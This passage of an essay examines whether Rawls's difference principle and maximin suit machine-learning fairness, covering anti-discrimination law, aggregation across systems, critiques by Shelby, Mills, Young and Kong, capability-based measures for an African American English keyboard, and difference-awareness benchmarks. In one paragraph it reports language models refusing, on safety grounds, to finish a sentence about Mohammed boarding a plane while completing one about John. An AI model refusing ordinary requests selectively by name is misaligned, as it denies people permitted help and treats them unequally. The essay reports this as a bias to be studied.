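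Maximin raises a similar question about alternatives. Hertweck and colleagues observe that an auditor can check equality from the actual results, but has to compare them with other feasible results to check maximin. To show that it had followed a Rawlsian rule, a lender would therefore have to disclose the models it rejected as well as its error rates.

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct racial discrimination in employment and in services available to the public. It also prohibits neutral rules that put a racial group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Member states may take positive action to compensate for disadvantage. But in cases about women's employment, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted preferences for equally qualified women only where employers assess each candidate individually.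 An automatic lower cut-off for a racial group would probably fail that test.

Developers also need data on race to find the worst-off group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of such data. The AI Act makes an exception, subject to safeguards, for processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and assisting judges. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, but federal rules require mortgage lenders to collect this data for monitoring.

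The approach with the fewest legal difficulties uses data on race to choose a single cut-off for everybody. Shah and colleagues' simplest method works this way. It finds the group in which the model is worst at telling good applicants from bad ones and sets the cut-off to suit that group. Suppose that, in this group, people who would repay have an average score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and people who would default average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cut-off for every applicant is then 0.5, which is one standard deviation from each average.

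Some legal risk remains even then. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. An employer is therefore safer choosing its cut-off before anyone applies than changing it after seeing who passed.

### When each decision is fair but the total is not

Hiring, lending and court systems affect the same people, and a rule that is best for the worst-off in each system may not be best for the worst-off overall. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, Franke (2024) argues that many Rawlsian proposals in machine learning rest on the mistaken assumption that if each system satisfies the difference principle on its own, society as a whole will too.

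Suppose an employer and a lender each choose between two systems. The table shows the benefit to group A, then the benefit to group B.

| | Maximin's choice | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5, 5 | 4, 20 |
| Lending | 5, 5 | 20, 4 |
| Total | 10, 10 | 24, 24 |

In each case maximin ranks a minimum of 5 above a minimum of 4. But if both organisations had chosen the other option, each group would have had 24 instead of 10. The Pareto principle and leximin would not change either choice, because each rejected option is worse for one of the groups.

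The problem also arises under theories of fairness other than Rawls's. Paseau and Saunders (2015) show in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two fair distributions can add up to an unfair one, and that the unfairness of two distributions can cancel out.

The example works because a different group loses out in each system. Suppose instead that the rejected lending option is also 4 for group A and 20 for group B. The rejected options then total 8 and 40, so maximin's totals of 10 and 10 are better for the worst-off group. In general, if the benefits can be added together and one group does worst under every option, giving that group as much as possible in each system also maximises its total.

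Racial discrimination is often closer to this second case. People who face prejudice from employers may well face it from lenders and courts too, and the language models described earlier matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in simulated trials. The aggregation problem therefore does less damage to a rule that protects a named racial minority than to training without group labels, where the people with the highest loss may change from one system to the next.

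Even for a group that always comes last, Rawls would look beyond the algorithms. *Transparency as design publicity* explains that he asked whether economic institutions as a whole, including taxation, did as much as possible for the worst-off. If the benefits in the hiring example were money, a government could accept the option that gives group A 4 and group B 20, then transfer 8 from B to A. Both groups would then have 12, compared with the 5 each that the employer could achieve alone.

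*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, uses examples and simulations and agrees that applying the difference principle locally is not enough. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality.

That is plausible for income, but an employer choosing software cannot introduce a basic income, and nobody can assume that the government will. Until it does, an applicant who loses a job because of a worse system gets no compensation. Even then, a transfer could compensate someone for an expensive loan, but it could not return the months a defendant spent in jail because of a wrong risk score.

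## Whether a fuller reading of Rawls answers the objection

Rawls's theory puts basic liberties first, so nobody may trade a defendant's freedom for a gain in income, even if the gain goes to the poor. The theory would therefore not treat money as compensation for those months in jail.

Lundgard noted that worst-group training drops equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and replaces a broad list of primary goods with one statistic. A defender of Rawls can use this observation to reply to Lundgard. The list includes the social bases of self-respect, and Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. The defender can say that software that demeans Black users fails Rawls's own test, however accurate it is, and that the computer scientists who left out that part of the test are at fault.

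### Liberty and opportunity before accuracy

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that an automated decision system can be fair by a statistical measure and still be unjust because it infringes basic rights and liberties. For example, the police might transcribe private calls without a warrant, using a speech recogniser that is equally accurate for every racial group.

A developer could write Rawls's order of priority into the training problem. Let O be the set of models that infringe nobody's basic liberties and leave fair opportunity intact. The problem is then

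min over θ in O, of R_max(θ)

Suppose a model trained on secretly recorded calls has a worst-group error rate of 10%, and one trained on recordings people agreed to share has a rate of 12%. Plain maximin selects the first. The ordered version excludes the first model and would select the second even if its error rate were 30%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly separates conditions about rights, which gains elsewhere cannot offset, from aspects of performance that developers may trade off.

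The hard part is deciding which models belong in O. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) turns Rawls's whole theory into detailed guidelines for organisations. Under these guidelines, AI systems must first respect everyone's basic liberties, including "freedom from psychological oppression". A system that helps to distribute jobs or school places must also correct for bias and explain its results. Otherwise, the organisation should not use AI for that purpose, however efficient it is. The difference principle applies only to systems that meet these conditions. A lending system that met them all would still fail the difference principle if it mainly benefited the bank's shareholders.

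Freedom from psychological oppression seems the most promising part of Rawls's theory for addressing Lundgard's problem, but Rawls listed it beside physical assault, which suggests that he meant something severe. A keyboard that suggests "be" after "she" is far less severe. If the phrase covered every suggestion that somebody found insulting, one insult would outweigh any gain in accuracy, because liberties have absolute priority over the difference principle. Any keyboard with millions of users will make a suggestion that insults someone, so this reading would forbid all such keyboards, including those trained to minimize average loss.

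Westerstrand acknowledges that the liberties conflict, since mass surveillance might prevent some assaults but would threaten freedom of thought. Westerstrand also acknowledges that the conditions on hiring are close to impossible to meet with current data, but argues that human recruiters should follow the principle too, and that any bias on their part does not lower the standard for software.

That is right about the standard, but it does little to help someone choose between two flawed procedures. Suppose that recruiters wrongly reject 40% of qualified Black applicants and a program wrongly rejects 25%. Neither meets the standard, but banning the program would increase the number of qualified people left without jobs.

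### What institutions can do for self-respect

Rawls thought self-respect mattered so much because people who consider their aims worthless have little reason to pursue them. Self-respect is an attitude people have towards themselves, so institutions cannot distribute it directly. They can only supply its social bases, such as equal rights and public recognition of everyone as an equal citizen. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes primary goods as both products of social cooperation and inputs to it. The social bases of self-respect fit this description well, because people who expect others to take them seriously have more reason to cooperate.

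These conditions are easier to check than feelings. In the interviews about writing tools, several Black participants disliked the red lines that spellcheckers put under names common among Black people. A company can test whether its spellchecker accepts those names as readily as names common among white people.

A spellchecker is less obviously one of the social bases of self-respect. Rawls was thinking mainly of major institutions, and a software company's red line under a word matters much less than the right to vote. The case is stronger when a court, a school or a benefits agency uses the software, because the slight then comes from an institution that is supposed to treat people as equals. The reply therefore works well for the Dutch childcare benefits case but much less well for spellchecking in a private text message.

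Adding recognition to the measure also brings back the problem of weighing missed words against insults. Suppose a system scores 80 for accuracy and 40 for recognition with AAE speakers, and 60 and 70 with another group. AAE speakers are worst-off if accuracy counts for less than 60% of the combined score, and the other group is worst-off if it counts for more.

Rawls could largely avoid this problem. As Shelby explains in *Race and Social Justice* (2004), everyone in Rawls's ideal society has equal liberties and fair opportunities, so the least advantaged are the people with the lowest income and wealth. No one there has to weigh money against civic standing, because everyone's standing is equal. A developer works in a society where standing is unequal, and so has to weigh the two. The developer could instead treat recognition as a condition for belonging to O. That would remove the need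 for a weight, but the developer would have to decide how much disrespect is too much.

### Rules for a society and rules for a program

Rawls called the difference principle a macro principle, not a micro one, so even a perfect measure would not show that the principle applies to a single model. Michelson adds that researchers who borrow principles meant for institutions have not based their ethical concerns on principles meant to guide individual actions.

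The argument for maximin also depends on the unusual choice that the representatives in the original position face. They do not know the relevant probabilities, they have little need for anything above the minimum that maximin secures, and some alternatives could be disastrous. They also choose once and for all. Rawls did not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general.

Few decisions about software call for the extreme caution of maximin. A developer can test a keyboard, estimate how often it fails and replace it next month. Some products even need to take risks. A program that recommends museums is not much use if it suggests another Impressionist collection to someone who has already seen ten, and one that used maximin to advise on horse races would always advise against betting. Extreme caution makes more sense for medical diagnosis, court decisions and international agreements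 on AI that would be hard to reverse. It makes little sense for autocomplete, which Hashimoto and colleagues used to test their method on people.

Rawls answered part of this objection. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a standard of equity from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. One can therefore give priority to the worst-off without being pessimistic about risk.

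Machine learning methods blur this distinction. Minimising the highest loss among labelled groups is closer to the standard of equity, because the developer knows which group is badly served. Training without labels also guards against the developer's ignorance of who the groups are, so it is partly a rule for handling uncertainty. The objection about risk is therefore stronger against the second method than against the first, or against Rawls.

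Deciding who is least advantaged is harder for a program than for a society. An insurer owned by its customers might charge each of them $100 to cover a possible loss of $10,000. If its software sometimes refuses valid claims, a customer whose claim is refused loses $10,100, but would have lost only $10,000 without insurance. If these customers count as the least advantaged, maximin requires closing the insurer. Rawls avoids this result because he defines the least advantaged as a broad group.

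The insurer's customers are easy to list, but a tool that predicts reoffending affects future victims of crime and the taxpayers who pay for prisons, as well as the people it scores. Including these other groups could change which group is worst-off. Rawls's theory gives no rule for deciding whom to include, because he applied it to a whole society.

A further difficulty is that the veil of ignorance hides probabilities from the representatives, so they cannot distinguish a system that wrongly refuses a hundred claims for every one it wrongly pays from a system that does the reverse. Developers have to make such choices. One could let the representatives know the error rates but not their own places in society, as the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did in a similar thought experiment. That seems sensible, but it removes one of Rawls's reasons for choosing maximin.

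### The case for applying Rawls to AI anyway

Buijsman accepts that Rawls had a whole society in mind but argues that a society cannot live up to his principles if only governments follow them. Companies also distribute benefits and harms, so they should care about the worst-off. Westerstrand includes every organisation that provides or deploys AI, because these organisations profoundly affect people's lives and can limit their ability to act as free and equal citizens.

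In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes the related argument that AI belongs to the basic structure because society's main institutions now work partly through technology, and AI increasingly shapes how they operate. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, notes that this can't simply be assumed, but that Gabriel argues strongly for it. His argument is convincing for AI used in a court or a welfare office, but it would need more support to cover every AI product that a company sells.

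Shelby suggests another way to apply Rawls's theory to some software, without using the difference principle. Rawls thought we should judge institutions as they actually operate, and he required officials to apply the rules impartially. If prejudice often distorts how a court applies fair laws, the court is unjust. Shelby had human officials in mind, but a judge who relies on a biased risk score produces the same distortion. The score would be unjust even if it were the most accurate one available for the worst-served group.

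Researchers who apply Rawls to AI also disagree about what to measure. Flavia Barsotti and Rüya Gökhan Koçer call a model fair if it does not make more systematic errors for one subgroup than for others. Such a rule is attractive because errors can reveal people whom a model serves badly even when nobody has listed their group in advance. Buijsman objects that the definition only compares groups with each other and does not identify the people who are worst off in society as a whole.

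Buijsman would look at welfare instead, and discusses a mortgage model that Zou and Khern-am-nuai adjusted for fairness. The adjustment raised the number of successful Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 but cut their average loan from about $258,000 to $164,000. It also more than quadrupled the overall rate of wrong approvals. Whether the difference principle favours the new model depends on how many of the extra borrowers would take on debts they could not repay, which the study did not report.

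This is much closer to Rawls than a count of errors is, but Buijsman admits that no measure of welfare works for every kind of decision. The suggested substitute is the good that a system distributes, such as loans or health. It is hard to say what that good would be for autocomplete, and it might well be accurate suggestions again.

### Racial discrimination and the difference principle

A more basic problem for worst-group training is that Rawls did not use the difference principle to judge racial discrimination. Shelby argues that equal citizenship and fair equality of opportunity rule out such discrimination before the difference principle applies. Silva also criticises researchers who apply the principle to groups defined by race or gender, because Rawls defines the worst-off by income.

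Rawls allowed one exception. If a society was too badly off to secure equal liberties and assigned basic rights by race, one might have to judge the arrangement from the position of the disfavoured race. The inequality would then be justified only if it benefited that race, which he thought would rarely if ever happen.

A gap between Black and white applicants is acceptable under maximin if no available model would do better for the Black applicants, but under fair equality of opportunity it is a sign that something is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose janitor over software engineer more often for AAE writers than for SAE writers. An employer who sorted equally qualified applicants this way would violate fair equality of opportunity, and no one would need to calculate a worst-group loss to show it.

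Buijsman reaches a similar conclusion about hiring and education, and proposes measuring whether groups succeed at similar rates after allowing for legitimate differences. Buijsman puts loans under the difference principle, however, while Shelby says that fair opportunity would require strong action against discrimination in lending too. Both can be right, because the difference principle can govern how much credit poor people should have, while refusing someone a loan because they are Black is discrimination regardless of the effect on the average borrower.

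The computer scientists' use of maximin for racial groups therefore departs from Rawls in its rule as well as its measure. That supports the defender's claim that Lundgard's objection is stronger against the algorithms than against Rawls. But fair opportunity concerns access to positions and the advantages that go with them, so it applies little to a keyboard that annoys someone texting a friend.

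### Mills and Shelby on ideal theory

The philosopher Charles Mills traced the problem back to the classical theorists of the social contract. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argued that they professed the equality of all people but in effect gave full moral standing only to white men. He also criticised Rawls's reliance on ideal theory, which works out principles for a society where everyone complies with them. Mills argued that a theory that starts from such a society neglects slavery, conquest and their effects, although these shaped the societies it is meant to guide.

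Shelby replies that Rawls did not inherit the older theorists' exclusions. Rawls explicitly denied that any race lacked the moral capacities that entitle people to equal justice. The representatives in the original position do not know their race because racial inequality exists, and hiding race prevents them from building that inequality into the principles.

The veil also lifts in stages. After the representatives agree on the principles, delegates design a constitution. They know general facts about their society but still not their own places in it. Shelby infers that they would know whether racism had disadvantaged some groups, and would therefore choose explicit protections against discrimination. Legislation comes next. In the last stage, people apply the laws to particular cases and may know all the facts.

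This sequence casts doubt on the comparison between the veil and training without group labels. A developer building a hiring system is working on a particular case, long after the first stage. Rawls's reason for hiding race from the people who choose basic principles does not apply to someone checking whether a finished system discriminates, though privacy or the law may still be good reasons to hide it.

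Shelby also argues that fair equality of opportunity would do much to address the effects of past racism. In the United States, it would require at least considerable redistribution of wealth, better access to education and jobs, and aggressive measures against discrimination. Someone born into a historically oppressed group might still have less money than they would have had without that history, but they would have the same prospects as anyone equally gifted and motivated.

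That is a strong answer to the charge that Rawls's principles permit racial injustice, but a weaker one to the charge that they give too little guidance on correcting it. Shelby concedes that ideal theory does not directly address compensation for past wrongs. Mills returned to the point in a 2013 critique of Shelby, objecting that Rawls's theory does not explain how to rectify racial injustices that have already happened.

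This part of Mills's criticism does succeed against Rawls, and it matters for machine learning because every model is trained on data from an unequal society. Fair opportunity gives the employer in the earlier example a goal, but it does not settle whether to use the less biased program in the meantime, or whether to favour applicants whose families suffered discrimination.

Silva goes further, arguing that Rawls's theory would permit a society to leave racism in place, or even introduce a new form of it, if this were a necessary step towards full justice. Silva bases an example on an exercise by Jane Elliott, an Iowa teacher who told her pupils after Martin Luther King's assassination that blue-eyed people were better than brown-eyed people. On Silva's reading, Rawls would call a society with this prejudice unjust because it had not realised his two principles, not because of the prejudice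 itself.

The contrast seems exaggerated. A society that gave brown-eyed people fewer rights and opportunities would violate Rawls's principles by acting on that prejudice. Rawls also required the steps towards justice to be morally permissible in themselves, though Silva is right that he was vague about what this meant. Silva's stronger point is that Rawls doesn't explain how such prejudice works or how anyone might notice it in a system's output.

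### Recognition and relational equality

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young did try to explain this in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She located much racism in habits that people follow without thinking, including jokes, images, bodily reactions and everyday judgments. These can do harm even when no official breaks a rule. Silva prefers Young's approach for AI because it relies on people comparing their experiences. A Black prisoner who is denied parole may blame bad luck until others in the community describe similar decisions. In the same way, women who discussed unwelcome remarks at work came to recognise them as sexual harassment.

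Young also objected to treating justice as a matter of distribution. She argued that rights, opportunities and self-respect cannot be divided like money, because they depend on what people can do and how they relate to one another. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies this argument to representational harms. It draws on Anderson's view that equality is a relationship in which no group is held in higher esteem than another, has its interests count for more, or holds unaccountable power over others.

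Such relationships can be harmed even when every statement is accurate. If most chief executives are men, a model that always portrays them as men may reflect the facts fairly closely. But Kong argues that it also reinforces the expectation that power belongs to men. More accurate training would not remove this harm, for the same reason it would not change how often "Maria" was the struggling student in a model's stories.

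Kong uses Young's idea of cultural imperialism to explain how a group can be ignored and stereotyped at once. The evidence on AAE fits this description. Spellcheckers have failed to recognise Black people's names, while chatbots asked to write AAE have used more of its features than real speakers do.

Kong argues that respect can't be brought back into the distributive framework by giving every group an equal share of it, because esteem and standing exist between people and can't be divided. Maximin makes the difficulty worse. Suppose we score two groups' social standing, and one policy gives them 5 and 5 while another gives them 6 and 9. Under maximin, we would choose the second because its lowest score is higher. But if standing means how people rank relative to each other, the second policy creates a hierarchy, and the lower group loses the equality it would have had under the first.

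Rawls avoids this mistake by putting equal citizenship under his first principle, where everyone has the same status and no inequality is allowed for the sake of the worst-off. He also distributes the social bases of self-respect, not respect itself. Kong's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to adding a "respect score" to a maximin objective than to Rawls's own theory.

Young's point about everyday habits applies to Rawls more directly. Shelby grants that Rawls paid little attention to the attitudes of individuals and private associations, but argues that in a just society these attitudes would be less urgent because they would no longer limit anyone's liberties or opportunities. Black users do not live in a just society, however, and a popular chatbot reaches far more people than a prejudiced neighbour does, even if the company that runs it is a private association.

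Distribution still matters on this account. Nancy Fraser argued that people are mistaken to expect either fair distribution or respect to bring about the other. Racial injustice involves low pay and unemployment as well as contempt, and solving one problem does not reliably solve the other. Kong agrees, and keeps distributive equality for harms such as lost jobs and income while using relational equality for stereotyping and erasure. On this view, maximin could still help a speech recogniser's worst-served users, but it would be only part of a standard for judging the system.

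The relational part is harder to turn into a training rule. Kong criticises attempts to fix stereotypes by balancing a model's outputs, such as by changing the race of the criminals in its pictures. If a model draws poor South Asian women when asked for people shoplifting groceries, replacing them with wealthy white men hides the connection between theft and poverty and does little for how the model portrays South Asian women elsewhere. Removing bad outputs can fail too. Kong cites a test in which language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but readily wrote that John flew to Hawaii. A filter that counted violent sentences would miss this difference because neither response contains one.

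## Measures that could detect what accuracy misses

A developer who filters out violent sentences has already decided what counts as harm. Lundgard proposes that developers decide this with the people affected, before anyone trains a model to reach an accuracy target. The five-step procedure draws on work by Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni on risk and capabilities in design.

### The five steps, applied to a keyboard

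1. Choose the capabilities that matter for this system, together with the people it affects.
2. Pick an indicator for each capability, such as a count, a rating or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. (This is optional, since testimony may be more useful left as it is.)
4. Combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign and retest the system until everyone affected reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

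For autocomplete, Lundgard suggests that AAE speakers might choose an enjoyable experience and the ability to contest or customise the predictions. A developer could check whether the keyboard has settings for contesting or customising them.

Suppose a company tries this on a messaging keyboard with a panel of AAE speakers. All the numbers here are invented. The panel wants the keyboard to handle their words accurately, to treat them with respect and to leave them in control. The keyboard leaves 90% of their correctly written AAE words alone, so it scores 0.9 for accuracy. Panel members rate how respectful the suggestions feel from 1 to 5, and the average is 2.2, which converts to (2.2 − 1)/4, or 0.3. For control, 90% of the panel can find the setting that turns AAE suggestions off, which gives 0.9. (Checking only that the setting exists would give full marks to one that nobody could find.)

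The average of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.7. If the baseline is 0.6, the keyboard passes, although its score for respect is half the baseline. It would pass even if that score were zero, because the average would still be 0.6.

Averaging undermines the reason for having several indicators. Lundgard follows Nussbaum in holding that capabilities share no single scale, but an average lets a gain of 0.1 in accuracy make up for a loss of 0.1 in respect. Using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, may not help. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Lundgard cites as a capability measure that works in practice, has used one since 2010 to combine health, education and income. But the keyboard's geometric mean is about 0.62, so it still passes.

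A separate baseline for each indicator serves the approach's purpose. The keyboard then fails on respect, and the company knows what to fix. The company should also report how many panel members fall below each baseline, since the average can meet a baseline even when some members do not.

### Which stereotyped errors hurt whom

Developers often guess which outputs people will find demeaning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, tested such guesses about gender in photo search. They asked 80 people in the United States whether everyday objects were stereotypically linked with men, women or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects were linked to a gender by most participants, such as handbags with women and trucks with men. Nobody linked keyboards to either gender, although earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to detect keyboards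 in photos of men as a stereotype.

The researchers then showed 600 people a made-up page of search results containing errors. Some people saw women wrongly returned in a search for ovens, some saw men in the same search, and some saw women in a search for bowls. The stereotyped errors had no statistically significant effect on participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes or the way they labelled photos afterwards.

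People did mind the errors, however. Another 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones, while the difference among men was 0.18 points and not statistically significant. In a larger study of 300 people, the differences were 0.67 for women and 0.33 for men. An error rate would miss this because it counts a woman mislabelled with an oven the same as a woman mislabelled with a bowl.

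Ratings of harm also need to be interpreted. In the larger study, men were more upset by errors that violated a stereotype than by errors that fitted one, especially when the object was something people wear, such as lipstick. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that developers should give such complaints less weight. That seems reasonable in this case, but a company free to discount some complaints could also dismiss those of AAE speakers as oversensitive.

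The studies did not test racial stereotypes, and most participants were white. They also measured harm by asking people to rate descriptions of errors, which may produce stronger reactions than meeting the same errors in daily use. But looking at one page of results is a weak test of whether stereotypes change beliefs, since any such change probably builds up over years.

### Defining and measuring representational harm

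People use "representational harm" both for what a system does and for what happens as a result. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the two using an idea from the philosophy of language. Insulting someone is an act performed in speaking, while the listener's humiliation is an effect of that act. On this account, a system's demeaning output is the act and the harm is its effect. A developer can count demeaning sentences by examining the output alone, but has to study people to find out how those sentences affect them.

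Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that an algorithm's harms include changes in people's thoughts and feelings, even if nobody behaves differently. For example, an applicant may get a loan but learn that the lender's software rated them a credit risk, and think less of themselves. Tested psychological questionnaires already exist for many such effects, including a four-question scale of perceived competence and a 23-question scale of feelings of inadequacy.

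These questionnaires are harder to use in a product. Frequent surveys annoy people, and those who answer may not be typical. People who have stopped using the product do not answer at all. Suppose that 60 of a keyboard's 100 AAE-speaking users feel respected and 40 do not. If half of the 40 stop using the keyboard, the share who feel respected rises from 60% to 75%, though the keyboard is no better. Chien and Danks expect that developers will often have to rely on changes in behaviour instead, perhaps including how often users delete a suggestion they have just accepted. But a keyboard's records still do not show why someone did something.

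Public tests of representational harm seem to get little use in industry. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose work included evaluating language-model systems for such harms. All 12 had run into problems that stopped them using public tests, and no more than two of them used any one test. They mainly complained that the tests did not measure what they were supposed to, or did not suit their product. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender.

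Many of the 12 participants had built their own tests from company data, so companies may be measuring these harms in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. Few of the people the researchers approached for the 2024 interviews agreed to take part, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each problem is. None of the participants described themselves as Black. If that is typical of the people who choose these tests, Lundgard's first step would be a real change.

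### Difference awareness

Most fairness tests reward a model for ignoring group membership, including 32 of the 37 benchmarks reviewed in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025). The paper introduces eight new benchmarks that test whether a model distinguishes between groups only when the differences matter. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it treats them alike. One question is about a clothing shop that bans headwear. American law generally requires employers to accommodate religion, so the shop could forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap but would have to allow a hijab.

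The benchmarks produce two scores. DiffAware is the share of the first 1,000 questions that the model gets right. CtxtAware is the number of those right answers divided by the total of those right answers and the times the model distinguished between groups when it should have treated them alike. If a model draws the right distinction 800 times and an unwarranted one 800 times, its DiffAware is 0.8 and its CtxtAware is 800/1,600, or 0.5.

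GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B had nearly perfect scores on two popular older benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware scores. A model might correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 of the questions, half of them about race, to test models meant to ignore group membership only when it is irrelevant.

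The scores depend on how the questions are presented, so a company could improve its score by changing the format. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong et al., 2026) varied the layout of the answer choices and whether the model explained itself before or after answering. On questions about which of two assumptions would be more harmful, GPT-5.5's DiffAware ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.51 to 0.64.

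In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the scores by quoting Rawls's principles in the prompt. They asked ten models to decide whether "liberty" or "difference" applied to a question and then answer it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on questions about affirmative action, such as whether anyone should make a special effort to recruit more Black or white Americans into an occupation.

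| Method | Right when groups should be treated differently | Right when groups should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 77% | 44% |
| Model chooses the principle first | 90% | 14% |
| Researchers supply the correct choice | 92% | 80% |

The gain in the first column came with a large loss on the other kind of question, because the model chose "difference" for 97% of the questions. It did well on both kinds only when the researchers told it which kind it was answering.

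The prompt also misuses Rawls. Zhang and colleagues wrongly take the liberty principle to mean treating groups alike and the difference principle to mean treating them differently. The prompt leaves out fair equality of opportunity, the principle that recruitment mainly falls under.

Some of the right answers also depend on political values, so a person who opposes affirmative action would score badly on those questions just for disagreeing. Wang and colleagues accept this. They advise people to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and generally not to average across them, because each score stands for a different commitment. The same reason applies to the keyboard.

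A model that answers such questions well may still treat people badly. Tang and colleagues therefore propose measuring how models behave in conversation. They have two copies of a model discuss a question, tell one that it is, for example, a Black physician, and count how often each copy adopts the other's answer after they disagree. In general, copies given a demographic identity adopted the other's answer less often than copies without one.

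The method could come close to measuring discourse inequality, because it can show whose arguments a model accepts. Researchers could have one copy of the model argue in African American English without stating its race, and test whether the other copy concedes less often than it does to the same argument in Standard American English.

### What participation costs

Lundgard acknowledges that participants asked what they want may have adaptive preferences, meaning that they unconsciously play down capabilities they have never had. Sen raised the same problem with measuring satisfaction. It would help to let the panel use a keyboard that handles AAE well for a few weeks before they choose the capabilities, but this would not undo low expectations formed over a lifetime.

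AAE speakers will also disagree with one another. Lundgard says the process should respect minority as well as majority interests, but a panel still has to settle on a list. If 70 people want the keyboard to suggest AAE and 30 find the idea insulting, a majority vote would exclude the concern of the 30. The company could keep both concerns as separate indicators, but a longer list makes it more likely that no keyboard will pass.

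Participation can be a token gesture if the company picks agreeable people or ignores what they say. Lundgard, following the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, answers that the capability approach can incorporate other theories that deal with power. That is true, but it doesn't protect a panel from either problem. Lundgard also accepts that participants may conclude that a system should not be built at all, which suggests a practical test. If the panel could not stop or delay a release, its role is probably token.

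Expense is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. Lundgard replies that machine learning is a well-funded field and that any adequate evaluation costs money. Some of the research described here cost little. Wang and colleagues paid $1.25 to each of the 300 people who rated errors in their larger study, or $375 in total. Harvey and colleagues paid $75 for an hour's interview, so interviewing 100 AAE speakers at that rate would cost $7,500. Redesigning the keyboard and testing it again would cost far more, and a small developer might not be able to afford several rounds.

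Privacy is a harder problem, because the company has to know who speaks AAE to report a score for them, and a record of someone's dialect can reveal their race to anyone who obtains it. Inferring dialect from private messages would be worse than asking, because people would not know the company had classified them. A panel of paid volunteers avoids labelling every user, and it can include people who have stopped using the keyboard. But volunteers may differ from other AAE speakers, and those most worried about surveillance are the least likely to join.

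### Accountability

Resourcists would object that measuring capabilities makes it harder to hold anyone to account. According to Lundgard, they think justice requires comparisons between people to be clear, not "murky". An error rate is hard to dispute, but a company that chooses its own capabilities, indicators and baselines can choose ones it will pass. In response, Lundgard accepts some loss of precision and proposes letting the people affected choose the measure.

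That only works if outsiders can see what the participants chose and whether the company kept to it. Before testing begins, the company could publish the survey questions, the baselines and how it recruited the panel. It could then report every score and let someone else repeat the test. The difference-awareness benchmarks are sensitive to format, which is a good reason to fix such details in advance.

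With those precautions, it is easier to hold a company to three separate scores than to one combined score. Anyone can understand that a keyboard scored 0.3 for respect against a baseline of 0.6. An overall score of 0.7 would meet the resourcist's demand for a single number, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

### Keeping maximin with a better measure

A developer can adopt these measures without giving up maximin. Let c_gi(θ) be group g's score on indicator i, and let b_i be the baseline for that indicator. The developer's problem is then

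min over θ of R_max(θ), subject to c_gi(θ) ≥ b_i for every group g and indicator i

Suppose the company has three versions of the keyboard, which all score well for control. These scores are also invented.

| Keyboard | Accuracy, AAE speakers | Accuracy, SAE speakers | Respect, AAE speakers | Respect, SAE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
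| Z | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Maximin on accuracy alone selects X. If a version must score at least 0.6 for respect, X is excluded, and maximin selects Y over Z because the worst-served group has an accuracy of 0.85 under Y and 0.70 under Z. Y might differ from X only by waiting until the user has written some AAE before suggesting any. The company cannot survey people at every step of training, but it can train several versions, test them with the panel and apply the rule to the results.

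Lundgard says the procedure aims for equal capabilities, but a baseline permits any amount of inequality above it, as the sufficientarian rule does. Raising the baseline repeatedly brings the procedure closer to maximin. If the company uses the same baseline for every indicator and raises it until only one keyboard passes, it chooses the keyboard whose lowest score is highest. This is again Y, with a lowest score of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for X and 0.6 for Z.

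Using a single baseline assumes that a score of 0.7 for respect is as good as a score of 0.7 for accuracy, which nobody has shown. Separate baselines require only a judgment about what is acceptable on each indicator. If no version of the keyboard meets every baseline, the company has to improve the keyboard, publicly lower a baseline or keep the product off the market.

### What user control settles

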